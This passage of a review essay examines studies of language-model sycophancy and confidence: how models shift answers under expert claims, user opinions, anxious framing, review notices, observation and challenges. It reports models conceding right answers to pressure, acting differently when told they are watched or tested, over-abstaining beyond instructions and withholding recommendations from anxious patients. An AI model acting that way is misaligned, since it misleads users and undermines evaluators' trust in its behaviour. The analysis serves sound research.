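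In another test, the user presented the option neutrally, endorsed it with "I believe the correct answer is", or said that an attending physician or a panel of senior economists had suggested it. Models generally switched more often as the claimed expertise increased. In Mistral and Qwen, the expert wording raised switching even on questions where the answers had not varied (*H* = 0). In GPT-5.4, it mainly raised switching on questions where they had.

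### When yielding to an expert is reasonable

Psychologists distinguish normative influence, where people go along with others to avoid conflict, from informational influence, where people go along because they think the others know better. Guo and colleagues compare pure sycophancy to normative influence, and changing an uncertain answer to informational influence. But an expert's opinion can be a good reason to change even a fairly confident answer.

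Suppose a model gives a 75% probability to yes, which is odds of 3 to 1, and the user says no. If people like her are right 60% of the time, she is 1.5 times as likely to say no when the answer is no as when it is yes. The odds fall to 2 to 1, or 67%, and the model should keep its answer. If she is a specialist who is right 90% of the time, that ratio is 9 instead of 1.5. The odds fall to 1 to 3, or 25%, and the model should switch. If the model had started at 99%, the same specialist's answer would have lowered its probability only to about 92%.

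An ideal reasoner would therefore switch more often when it was less sure and when the user was more expert, and Guo and colleagues found both patterns. The calculation assumes that the specialist's mistakes are independent of the model's and that she really is a specialist, which a chatbot usually cannot check.

*Who Endorsed It?* (2026) varied the expertise of the person endorsing an answer to a medical question. A first-year medical student's endorsement hardly affected accuracy. A board-certified physician's endorsement raised accuracy by 38 points when the endorsed answer was right and lowered it by 36 points when it was wrong. By the earlier calculation, following the physicians would improve accuracy overall if they were right at least 48% of the time, as real physicians presumably would be on most questions.

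Models also became more confident in wrong answers that an expert had endorsed. That could endanger a patient, but a sensible person who trusted the expert would become more confident too. These errors show that a false claim of expertise can do a lot of damage, but not that the models gave expertise too much weight.

The same caution applies to models that grade texts. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), nine models decided, for example, whether a text was toxic or a prompt was safe, and then faced a challenge. When only two verdicts were possible, the models changed their verdict 14% of the time after mild doubt, 22% after a claim of expert authority, and 32% after a claim that three reviewers disagreed. For most kinds of challenge, 56% to 63% of the changes moved away from the right answer. A judge that is right 60% of the time and changes its verdicts at random will also make 60% of its changes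 in the wrong direction, so these percentages alone don't show that the models did worse than chance.

### Separating evidence from agreement

Researchers can test whether a model is responding to evidence or to the user by comparing the effect of the user's opinion with that of the same opinion held by someone else. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models for probabilities in three versions of each question. In the first, nobody gave an opinion. In the second, a person identified only by a common first name believed that a certain outcome would occur, and in the third, the user believed it. If the opinion matters only as evidence, the second and third versions should affect the model's probabilities about equally.

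They measured the average change in log-odds. The table shows how these changes would affect a probability of 60%, assuming the log-odds use natural logarithms.

| Model | After a third party's opinion | After the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59% | 83% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 66% | 74% |
| Phi-4 14B | 64% | 67% |
| GPT-4o mini | 67% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62% | 64% |

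The two small Llama models shifted their answers toward the user's opinion but barely toward the other person's. Most of GPT-4o mini's shift also occurred when the opinion was someone else's, so comparing its answers only with those it gave when no opinion was stated would have made it seem much more sycophantic.

The remaining gap could still be justified. A user who asks how a negotiation will end may know more about it than she has written, while the model has no information about what someone identified only by a first name knows. Mentioning somebody else's opinion may also hint at the user's own, which would make the gap smaller than the real effect of the user stating her view.

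Atwell and colleagues also asked each model for the probabilities needed to apply Bayes' rule, then calculated what its answer should have been given the evidence in the question. The user's opinion tended to increase the error when the model had already overreacted to the evidence and reduce it when the model had underreacted. However, their calculation leaves out the user's opinion, so a model that gave that opinion exactly the right weight would still appear to be wrong.

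A better test would tell the model how reliable each person is. Researchers could say that the user had been right on nine of her last ten similar questions, or on five, and repeat the test with a third party who has the same records. A model that treats opinions as evidence should follow whoever has the better record, while one that favours the user should follow her even when her record is poor. Researchers could also include a user who hopes the answer is yes but says she has no idea whether it is. Because her hope is not evidence, a shift towards yes would be a much clearer sign of sycophancy.

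The versions must also describe the same facts. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) compares a prompt in which a user writes that everyone at a meeting disliked her idea with a neutral version in which people were quiet after she presented it. A model should answer these differently, because dislike and silence are different evidence. According to the article, comparing such prompts is therefore not enough to establish sycophancy, and a researcher must also explain how the user's cue made the answer worse.

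### Frightened patients

Some users show fear instead of an opinion. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, asked four chatbots what terms such as "rare" and "common" mean when they describe medical risks. Half of the 800 questions to each chatbot used anxious wording. Anxious wording made the chatbots' answers 69% longer and multiplied by 4.6 the odds that a chatbot would avoid giving a number.

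Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave no number for 43% of the anxious questions and, by subtraction, 19% of the calm ones. For Grok 2.0, the figures were 91% and 61%. ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 rarely gave a number for either kind of question, so they had little room to give fewer.

A longer, gentler answer may comfort a frightened patient, but patients generally prefer a numerical risk. They can also badly misread verbal descriptions of risk. In earlier research, people took "common" to mean 59% on average, but European guidance on side effects uses it for 1% to 10%.

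When Jackson and colleagues required the chatbots to give a number, the number for most terms also changed with the patient's anxiety or the severity of the illness. Omitting a number, by contrast, could be a change only in what the chatbots reported. The chatbots were interpreting a word, not estimating a patient's risk, so these results aren't direct evidence about their confidence in a medical judgment.

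Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, come closer to that. They gave three newer models the details of 67 real patients with an unruptured brain aneurysm and asked whether to treat it. This is often a close decision because treatment can also cause harm. All three models gave a definite recommendation in every case when the details read like a clinician's summary. Claude Opus 4.6 gave no definite recommendation in four cases when the same facts came from a calm patient, and in 13 when the patient added that she was anxious about treatment. In ten cases it recommended treatment to the calm patient but gave the anxious one no definite recommendation, and it never did the reverse.

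Patients' anxiety evidently doesn't make all models more cautious. GPT-5.4 hedged in at most one case, whatever the patient felt. Gemini 3 Pro's answers to patients who feared leaving the aneurysm alone were the most sympathetic in the comparison and contained the most expressions of confidence, with few hedges.

Claude's hedges could be a mild form of sycophancy, since they spared patients the advice they feared. But a patient's dread of surgery is a legitimate consideration in a close decision, and a doctor might well respond to it by laying out both options. Asking the model separately for the chance that the aneurysm will rupture would help distinguish these explanations, because the patient's feelings about treatment shouldn't change that figure.

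### Softer wording and softer judgments

*Pander Score* (2026) argues that sycophancy is a matter of degree. Suppose an employee who is nearly certain that a deal will fall through tells her optimistic boss that it "might not work out but there is still hope". She has conveyed far more hope than she has, but a test that counts changed answers would miss this because she hasn't agreed with him.

A tactful employee could also say, "I see why you're optimistic, and I may be missing something, but I think this deal is dead." That sentence hedges more but concedes nothing. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, found that common measures of sycophancy don't separate hedging from concession. They had a model rewrite critical replies to posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal conflict. The rewrites were meant to be more receptive,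 with more hedges and more acknowledgement of the other side. They kept the original verdict 98% of the time but scored as considerably more sycophantic. In an experiment with 200 people, participants preferred the receptive versions even when they thought the poster was in the wrong.

To measure deference in the verdict itself, Isley and colleagues presented each conflict twice, once in the poster's own words and once as a neutral third-person account. A score of 0.5 means that neither version led to harsher verdicts more often than the other, and 0.56 means that the neutral account led to a harsher verdict 12 percentage points more often than a milder one. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50.

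Asking for a more receptive style also changed the models' verdicts. Claude's score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini's from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models first wrote their normal answers and then rewrote them without changing the judgment, the answers became much more receptive, but Claude scored only 0.48 and Gemini 0.50. Committing to a judgment first largely kept the request for tact from changing it, whereas early commitment simplified the thoughts of Tetlock's accountable participants.

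These scores measure who the model blamed, not how sure it was. A model that softened "you were clearly wrong" to "you were probably wrong" for the poster might still score 0.5. *Pander Score* points out that the probability a model reports when asked can differ from the confidence it expresses in ordinary replies, so asking for a probability might not reveal the change.

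## Language models told that their answers will be reviewed or watched

Researchers can also tell a model in the prompt that somebody will review its answer, without revealing the reviewer's views. This is closest to the condition in which Tetlock's participants expected to meet a stranger and wrote more complex thoughts.

In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave arithmetic and calendar problems, such as converting a number to another base, to GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that anyone can download. In one comparison, they praised either caution or competence in the prompt. In the other, they either told the model "your reasoning will be reviewed, show steps" or asked for only the final answer, as briefly as possible. They ran each prompt 24 times at each of two reasoning settings, medium and high.

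### Praise for caution and praise for competence

The caution prompt rewarded hedging when the model was uncertain, and the competence prompt rewarded confident, concise answers. So this audience had a known view about how sure the model should sound, but not about the answer. A model that hedged more after the caution prompt was roughly following its instructions.

When the prompt praised caution, the model hedged in 12.5% of runs at the medium reasoning setting and 16.7% at the high setting. It hedged in 4.2% of runs at each setting when the prompt praised competence. Ahmed and colleagues also counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers with neither a hedge nor a refusal. They report 4 when the prompt praised caution and 8 when it praised competence, but don't say whether these counts cover one reasoning setting or both.

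Their other figures are mostly enough to work this out. If 9 answers are wrong and only 3 answers contain a hedge, at least 6 wrong answers have no hedge. The table gives the result of the same reasoning for every combination, assuming the model never refused.

| Prompt | Reasoning setting | Right answers out of 24 | Runs with a hedge | Possible confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for caution | Medium | 15 | 3 | 6 to 9 |
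| Praise for competence | Medium | 15 | 1 | 8 or 9 |
| Praise for caution | High | 19 | 4 | 1 to 5 |
| Praise for competence | High | 16 | 1 | 7 or 8 |
| Review, show steps | Medium | 15 | 0 | 9 |
| Brief answer only | Medium | 16 | 1 | 7 or 8 |
| Review, show steps | High | 18 | 2 | 4 to 6 |
| Brief answer only | High | 16 | 0 | 8 |

The reported counts of 4 confident errors under caution and 8 under competence fit only the high setting. They can't be pooled counts, because pooling both settings would give at least 7 under caution and 15 under competence.

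At that setting, praise for caution reduced confident errors mainly because the model got more problems right. The model made 8 errors when praised for competence and hedged none of them. When praised for caution, it made 5 errors and hedged one. Confident errors therefore fell from 8 to 4, with three replaced by right answers and one by a hedged error. The other three hedges under praise for caution were on right answers.

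The difference could also easily be due to chance. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.32 for 4 errors in 24 runs against 8 in 24. A paired test could be more sensitive because both prompts used the same problems. But even in the best case, where four problems produced a confident error only under competence and none only under caution, the p-value would be 0.125. If the true rates were 17% and 33%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 105 runs per prompt. The difference in hedges is also inconclusive, with 7 in 48 runs under caution and 2 in 48 under competence over both settings, a p-value of about 0.16.

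A user might not even have seen these hedges. Ahmed and colleagues report that under caution, every response met their "answer-only" standard, which for a numerical problem means a number with no words. The hedges were therefore presumably in the model's working, which was about 550 characters longer under caution and so could have contained more hedges even if the model was no less sure.

### "Your reasoning will be reviewed"

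The review prompt lengthened the model's reasoning by 1,296 characters at the medium setting and 1,111 at the high setting. Accuracy barely changed, with one fewer problem correct at the medium setting and two more at the high setting.

Ahmed and colleagues report 2 confident errors with the review prompt and 4 with the brief one, at both reasoning settings. Their accuracy and hedging figures imply higher counts, as the table shows, unless the model refused quite a few arithmetic problems. That seems unlikely, because they report almost no refusals on similar problems elsewhere. According to the table, the review prompt produced slightly more confident errors than the brief one at the medium setting and fewer at the high setting.

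The longer reasoning is a solid result, but mentioning the reviewer may not have caused it. The prompt that mentioned the reviewer also asked for steps, while the other asked for brevity, and a model that follows instructions will write more when asked for steps even without a reviewer. Asking for steps in both prompts and mentioning the reviewer in only one would have shown whether the reviewer made a difference.

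Longer reasoning also doesn't show how sure a model is. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that changes in reasoning length were not consistently related to changes in confidence across models.

Arithmetic is also an odd way to test the effect of an unknown audience, because any reviewer would want the right number. There are no opposing views to consider, as there were with capital punishment. Preemptive self-criticism would mean checking the calculation, which should have raised accuracy if it had happened often.

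### Debates under observation

*AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (Covas and Hidalgo Toledo, 2026) reports on 100 debates about whether artificial intelligence has consciousness, a question without an agreed answer. Each debate had four copies of GPT-5.2 and lasted ten rounds. The prompts told the copies different things about who was observing them, with 20 debates per version.

The main measure was the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The more we look, the less we see" has eight words, six of them different, so its ratio is 0.75. The table shows the average length of a message and how much this ratio rose between the first and last rounds of a debate.

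| What the prompt said | Rise in ratio | Characters per message |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are observing and evaluating | 24.9% | 1,205 |
| Somebody is observing and evaluating | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| An AI system is observing and evaluating, with no humans | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody is observing | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| Researchers are the audience but are not observing or evaluating | 17.7% | 1,239 |

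The five versions differed significantly overall in how much the ratio rose (*p* = .031). After correction for multiple comparisons, only the first and last rows differed significantly. The rise did not differ significantly between being observed by researchers and being unobserved, the comparison the paper's title suggests, or between human and AI observers. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo nevertheless draw conclusions about the automated auditing of AI systems from the difference between human and AI observers.

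Messages were significantly longer in the passive-audience version than in every other version, but only by about 3%. A reader would not notice an extra 40 characters in a message of 1,200. The extra length may help explain why the ratio rose least in this version, since longer texts repeat more words. Checking this would require message lengths from the first and last rounds, but Covas and Hidalgo Toledo give only averages over whole debates.

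The paper also reports a replication of four of the versions. Three of the four averages matched the originals to the first decimal place, and the fourth differed by half a point. With 20 debates per version, two independent runs should typically differ by one or two points by chance. These runs may not have been fully independent, so the match adds little confidence in the results.

Vocabulary and length don't measure confidence or the complexity of reasoning. A speaker can say "I am completely certain" in varied or repetitive language. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo say that their ratio does not capture the quality of an argument. When they read the messages, they found the same philosophical positions at a similar level of sophistication in every version, though the observed copies used more numbered lists and bold headings. A numbered list of four considerations would score only 3 on Tetlock's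 scale if nothing connected them, however thorough it looked. Coders could score the existing messages for integrative complexity and count their hedges, which would make the experiment much more relevant to accountability.

### Whether hedges mark weaker answers

If telling a model that its answers will be reviewed did make it hedge more, the extra hedges would help a reader only if they appeared mainly on its weaker answers.

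In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no obviously right answer. After a model gave its verdict, another model identified the type of argument it had used and asked the critical questions that go with that type. If the first model had argued from consequences, for example, it might have to say how likely those consequences were. Two judge models then scored the first model's replies on several criteria, including whether they gave adequate grounds for the conclusion.

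Poorly grounded replies used words such as "might" and "could" 1.34 times per 100 words, compared with 0.88 in well-grounded replies. They also more often expressed personal doubt (27% against 19%). Length doesn't explain these differences, since the typical poorly grounded reply was slightly shorter (738 words against 767).

However, the hedges may have caused some of the low scores. A model might argue that you should tell a friend about her partner's affair, then concede under questioning that this might be wrong if she already suspects it. The concession narrows the claim, and Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring doesn't distinguish justified narrowing from evasion. The comparison also partly reflects differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 accounted for 68% of all failures, and Claude expressed personal doubt about twice as often as the other models.

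Factual questions avoid the first problem because their answers are right or wrong. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five open models 142 such questions, each in a complete version and in one that left out a key detail, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% against 40%), but 75% of wrong answers had no hedge. The wording was a poor guide to whether an answer was right, scoring 0.56 where chance is 0.5.

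The models also hedged only slightly more when a question was missing a detail and they had to guess what it meant. When they answered anyway, their error rate rose from 39% to 52%, but the share of wrong answers that included a hedge rose only from 22% to 27%, which was not a significant increase.

Language models seem to leave out some of the hedges in their reasoning when they answer the user. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), QwQ-32B and a DeepSeek model hedged about a third less often in their explanations than in their reasoning, while Claude hedged only 3% less often. Hedging in the reasoning also varied little with how the researchers posed the question, which suggests that a prompt's wording affects the explanation more than the reasoning. An experiment that tells models their answers will be reviewed should therefore count hedges in the reasoning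 and the answer separately.

### The missing experiment

A full test would vary both what the model is told about the reviewer's opinion and when it is told about the review, while recording token probability and stated confidence. No published study seems to have done this.

| | Notice before the evidence | Notice after the evidence, before the answer | Notice after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
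| Reviewer's view unknown | More complex reasoning, better calibration | Little or no improvement | Simpler, more one-sided reasoning |
| Reviewer's view known | Answer moves towards the reviewer | Answer probably still moves towards the reviewer | Reasons for the answer already given |

Late notice of a review may affect language models differently than it affects people. A model processes its prompt from left to right, so notice that comes after the evidence can't change how the model first processed that evidence. But the model can still draw on every word of the evidence when it answers, whereas Tetlock and Kim's late group had only their memories. If late notice improved a model's calibration as much as early notice did, that would support the idea that the late group's results were due to relying on memory.

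The closest existing study is *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues put a sentence of praise, criticism or nonsense before questions to three small models and recorded the models' stated and internal confidence. Praise, such as "Your last answer was perfect", raised average stated confidence from 8.43 to 8.81 out of 10. Criticism raised it to 8.61. Nonsense, such as "Yesterday I talked to my toaster about philosophy", raised it to 8.65, so more than half of the effect of praise might come from adding any sentence at all.

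All three added sentences also weakened the correlation between stated confidence and token probability, from 0.27 to between 0.13 and 0.18. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tone changes how confident a model sounds without making that confidence better grounded. They don't report whether average token probability also changed, so we can't tell how much of the effect was limited to stated confidence. The added sentences were about past answers or the model's ability, and none said that anyone would review the next answer.

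An experiment that tells a model its answers will be reviewed needs a control sentence of similar length in the same position. The control should probably also mention a person. Sadi and colleagues found that answers to medical questions were about 45% longer when the user claimed to be a patient, a physician or a researcher than when the user gave no identity. Researchers should also test several wordings of the review notice. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), the effect of making GPT-4.1 Mini individually rather than collectively responsible depended partly on how emphatic the wording was.

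The questions should include multiple-choice questions with known answers, to measure calibration, and contested questions, which have another side to consider. Every version should make the same request for steps. To record stated confidence, researchers could use a prompt from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which shows a model its own answer and offers ten categories from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

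If a model's reasoning ends with "so the answer is B", the token probability of B will be close to 100%, however uncertain the earlier reasoning was. Researchers could measure this probability before the model reasons, or measure how often repeated answers agree instead. Even without written reasoning, token probabilities averaged about 0.88 for the instruction-tuned models in Zhang and colleagues' study, which leaves little room to detect an increase.

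To tell whether a model is adjusting its stated confidence for a reviewer, researchers need to compare how stated confidence and token probability each change when the reviewer is added. A gap between the two would not be enough by itself, because stated confidence evidently draws on other information even without an audience. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that a model's internal activity just after its answer explained a good deal of the variation in its stated confidence that token probability did not.

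Researchers can also run a test similar to cancelling a discussion after people have prepared for it. Suppose a model states 80% confidence with the control sentence and 65% when it expects a review. The researcher deletes the review notice, keeps the reasoning the model wrote while the notice was there, and asks for its confidence again. If the model still states 65%, the notice lowered its confidence by changing the reasoning. If it returns to 80%, the notice affected only the stated confidence. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) used a similar method with other kinds of added context and found that models stated different confidence in the same reasoning depending on the surrounding context.

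The experiment would need far more than 24 runs per condition. Testing whether the effect of a review depends on its timing takes about twice as many runs per condition as testing for the effect itself, so about 200 would be sensible for differences as large as those in Ahmed and colleagues' counts. With six review conditions and three controls, one for each position of the notice, that comes to roughly 1,900 runs per model. This is feasible, since the forum post *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k* used 32,000 runs on six models to study refusals.

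## Language models defending or dropping an earlier answer

Tetlock's participants left out objections to a policy once they had rated it and expected to defend the rating. When challenged, chatbots seem to sometimes stick to a wrong answer and sometimes drop a right one as soon as the user sounds doubtful. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) produced both reactions in the same models.

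### Showing or hiding the first answer

The researchers first asked a model a question with two options, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. The model replied with the letter of one option. They estimated its confidence from the token probabilities of the two letters, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions. Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, was right about 76% of the time.

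The researchers then asked the model for a final answer and added advice presented as coming from a second language model. This adviser did not exist, so the researchers could choose its answers and accuracy. The prompt gave its accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The adviser's answer agreed with the model's first answer, disagreed with it, or was blanked out.

In half of the conditions, the model could see its own first answer in the conversation. In the other half, the researchers replaced the answer's letter with "xx". This wouldn't work with a person, who would remember her answer. Gemma has access only to the text it receives, so replacing the letter removes its commitment to the first answer, while the researchers still have that answer and its confidence on file.

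A model that can't see its earlier answer is in much the same position as one that reads a suggestion before answering, so it isn't really revising that answer. The difference between the shown and hidden conditions therefore measures the effect of having committed to an answer.

### How far advice should move a model

Suppose a model is 70% confident in its first answer, which is odds of 7 to 3. An adviser who is right 70% of the time is 7/3 times as likely to pick that answer if it is right as if it is wrong. If the adviser agrees, the odds become

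7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, or about 84%.

If the adviser disagrees, they become

7/3 × 3/7 = 1, or 50%.

In general, a model with confidence *p* that hears disagreement from an adviser with accuracy *a* should end up at

*p*(1 − *a*) / (*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*).

This is below 50% whenever *a* is greater than *p*, so the model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its answer. An adviser who is right 50% of the time on a two-option question does no better than chance, so the advice should not change the model's answer or its confidence.

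The prompt said that the adviser had trained on exactly the same dataset as the model, so the two might share some mistakes. Agreement would then justify less than 84% confidence in the model's answer. Disagreement would still justify 50% confidence if the two were equally reliable, since each would be equally likely to be right.

### Sticking with a visible answer

When Gemma 3 12B was shown its first answer, it never changed that answer unless the adviser disagreed. When the answer was hidden and the model received no advice, it gave a different answer roughly 12% of the time. Showing the model its first answer raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, although this gave it no new information about the city.

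The table shows how often four models dropped their first answer when the adviser disagreed, averaged over all levels of adviser accuracy.

| Model | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85% | 39% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 84% |
| o1-preview | 82% | 36% |

GPT-4o gave way to the adviser almost as often when its earlier answer was visible as when it was hidden. But without advice, it changed a visible answer only 0.7% of the time, compared with 35% for a hidden one. A fifth model, a small one from DeepSeek, switched more often when the adviser agreed than when it disagreed, so the researchers didn't analyse it further.

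To test whether Gemma was simply copying the letter it saw, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even, which it could always answer correctly, and showed it a wrong first answer as its own. It changed the wrong answer 75% of the time, compared with 9% for its real answers, so it was evidently still taking the question into account.

In another test, they told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size. The effect disappeared, and Gemma changed the answer 33% of the time when it was visible and 31% when it was hidden. A model that was weighing evidence would be expected to give more weight to another model's answer than to its own. The other model's answer is new information, even if nobody knows how accurate that model is, while Gemma could work out its own answer again from the question. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the models have a drive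 to be consistent with themselves.

### Giving way to disagreement

The table below shows each model's average final confidence in its first answer minus the Bayesian figure, in percentage points. A positive number means the model was too confident.

| Advice | Gemma 3 12B, hidden | Gemma 3 12B, shown | Gemma 3 27B, hidden | Gemma 3 27B, shown | GPT-4o, hidden | GPT-4o, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
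| None | 0 | +21 | −8 | +14 | −15 | +14 |
| Agrees | +5 | +9 | +3 | +7 | −2 | +5 |
| Disagrees | −30 | +9 | −34 | +1 | −31 | −25 |

When its answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B lowered its confidence after disagreement by an average of 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule. After agreement, it raised its confidence by an average of 1.1 times as much as it should have. In the earlier example, these averages would take a model from 70% to about 18% instead of 50% when the adviser disagrees, and to about 86% instead of 84% when the adviser agrees.

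When the answer was visible, the ratio for disagreement was 2.0, after the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing it. In the same example, disagreement would lower the model's confidence by 40 points and seeing its own answer would raise it by 21, leaving it at 51%. That is almost exactly right, but only because two large errors cancel. Gemma 3 27B's score of +1 probably arose the same way.

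The ratios are a little unreliable because they divide by the recommended change. For a 50% adviser, that change is zero, so the ratio is undefined. When a model starts out nearly certain, the recommended change is tiny, so even a modest drop in certainty produces a huge ratio.

The switching points, meaning the confidence levels at which the model switched half the time, are easier to interpret. With its answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B should have had a switching point equal to the adviser's accuracy. For advisers who were right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, its switching points were 77%, 92% and 96%. It gave an adviser who did no better than chance the weight deserved by one who is right about three quarters of the time. Some of this may have little to do with advice, because the adviser's letter was the only answer in the conversation and a model might lean towards a letter just because it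 is there.

The claim that models overreact to disagreement but not to agreement also holds better for some models than for others. When the researchers hid GPT-4o's answer and gave it no advice, its confidence fell 15 points below the Bayesian figure. If that drop also occurred when there was advice, disagreement lowered GPT-4o's confidence by about 16 points too much and agreement raised it by a similar excess, about 13 points. The same adjustment gives 26 and 11 points for Gemma 3 27B. Only Gemma 3 12B, at 30 and 5 points, reacted very unevenly to disagreement and agreement.

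### Whether this is defensive bolstering

Models and Tetlock's committed participants both favoured a position they had already taken. But commitment affected people's thoughts only when they expected an audience, whereas Gemma's confidence in its answer rose without one. Kumaran and colleagues draw a closer human parallel with choice-supportive bias, the tendency to think better of an option because one chose it. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) looked for this bias in 19 models and compared them with 284 people. They found that the bias may be weaker in larger models and that it grew when instructions gave the models a sense of control.

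Bolstering also involves thinking up reasons for a position, but these models answered with only a single letter, so it is unknown whether Gemma would have listed fewer objections to its answer, as the accountable participants did, or just repeated it.

The models' readiness to give way looks like the opposite of bolstering, but Tetlock's participants wrote down their thoughts before anyone had disagreed with them. Some of them might also have given way if challenged. People don't weigh advice perfectly. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants relied too much on overconfident advisers and paid too little attention to whether an adviser was surer than usual about a particular judgment, which was a good guide to whether the advice was right.

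It is doubtful that the study by Kumaran and colleagues involved an audience. The adviser was another model that would never see the final answer and had no feelings to hurt. Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy can't fully explain their results, because a sycophantic model should overreact to agreement too. This argument is weaker than it seems, because a model that starts at 80% confidence can gain at most 20 points from agreement but lose up to 80 from disagreement. The advice also reached the model in a user's message, which said the model could change its answer if it wanted. A model could take that as a hint from the user, whoever the adviser was. The hint would be much weaker if the same advice appeared in a search result that the model looked up itself.

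### Newer models under challenge

No one seems to have repeated the shown-or-hidden comparison on the leading models of 2026. Repeating it would be easy, because counting changed answers doesn't require token probabilities, and the researchers tested o1-preview without them. Newer studies mostly leave the first answer visible and vary how the model is challenged.

*Who Flips?* (2026) comes closest to removing the audience. After seven frontier models had answered correctly, the study showed them a coherent argument for a wrong option, with no user expressing disagreement. The share of correct answers that flipped ranged from 17.5% to 97.3% across models. On average, flip rates were about 7 percentage points higher when the study attributed the counterargument to the model itself. This fits the finding that Gemma stuck only to answers it took to be its own, but here the models' preference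 for their own views made them less consistent.

Other challenges contain no argument. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026), a single "Are you sure?" often led Claude to abandon its recommended price for one that had been suggested to it, even an implausible one. ChatGPT revised its recommendations more cautiously. The question gives a model no information about prices, though it suggests the user is unhappy with the answer.

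A challenge can also make a model check its work, which Gemma couldn't do because it answered with a single letter. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) includes transcripts in which researchers asked models for a final answer, sometimes after the user said they were "fairly confident" that something was wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to that statement by redoing a long calculation from the start. In another transcript, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped partway and guessed wrong, then changed to the right answer. These are only examples, but a test that counts every changed answer as weakness would also count Sonnet's correction.

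Challenging a model's answers can greatly reduce its overall accuracy. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that two small models switched to a wrong answer about 42% of the time when they had been right, and switched to the right answer about 13% of the time when they had been wrong. At those rates, challenges lower accuracy unless fewer than about a quarter of the model's original answers were right. The models did not necessarily give up right answers more readily than wrong ones. If a model dropped 42% of its wrong answers and picked at random among three alternatives, it would correct only 14% of its wrong answers.

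### Whether confidence affects what a model does

In the latitude experiment, models changed their answers less often when they had started out more confident. This is only a correlation, and token probability could be a by-product that doesn't influence the decision. Kumaran and another group of researchers tested whether it does in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using models' choice between answering and abstaining.

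GPT-4o first answered 1,000 four-option questions and got 64% right. Researchers then added an option to abstain and warned, falsely, that some questions might have no correct answer. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions and got 69% of the rest right. Its original confidence was a far better predictor of abstention than question difficulty. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

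GPT-4o was also much more cautious than instructed. The researchers told it to answer if its confidence was above a given threshold, but with a threshold of 46%, it abstained about half the time when its confidence was 80%.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They first recorded this activity on questions where the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and on questions where it barely did. They then added or subtracted the difference between the two sets of recordings while the model worked on new questions. Gemma abstained 28% of the time normally, 66.5% when pushed towards low confidence, and 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence.

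Accuracy on the questions Gemma answered fell only from 59% to 54%, which implies that about half of the additional answers were right, compared with the quarter expected from guessing. Low confidence made Gemma withhold many correct answers along with the wrong ones.

The effect is impressively large, but the method partly guarantees its direction. The researchers defined high confidence by how strongly the model preferred answering to abstaining, so strengthening that preference should reduce abstention.

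*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a follow-up on newer models, avoids this problem. Eight models answered questions and stated their confidence before they knew they would have a later decision to make. Each model then saw its answer again and chose either to give it to a fictitious user or to say "I don't know". In Gemma 4, Kumaran changed the internal activity associated with stated confidence, measured before the model was told about abstaining, and this changed how often the model withheld its answer.

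The models' stated confidence predicted which answers they would stand by better than it predicted which answers were right. The average difference was 0.16 on the discrimination scale, where 0.5 is chance. Token probability predicted both almost equally well. In four models that answered without written reasoning, Kumaran also removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. The remainder still predicted whether a model would stand by its answer (typically 0.64) but not whether the answer was right (0.49).

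Kumaran interprets this remainder as a readiness to commit. It could also be an ordinary mistake in how a model assesses its answer, if the model repeats the mistake when deciding whether to pass the answer on. On either reading, a stated confidence of 90% is a better guide to whether the model will stand by its answer than to whether the answer is right. Vullioud and colleagues also described confidence in people as a commitment, but people stake their reputation on it. The models in these experiments had nothing at stake, so if their stated confidence works like a commitment, that probably comes from human writing or from how their developers trained them.

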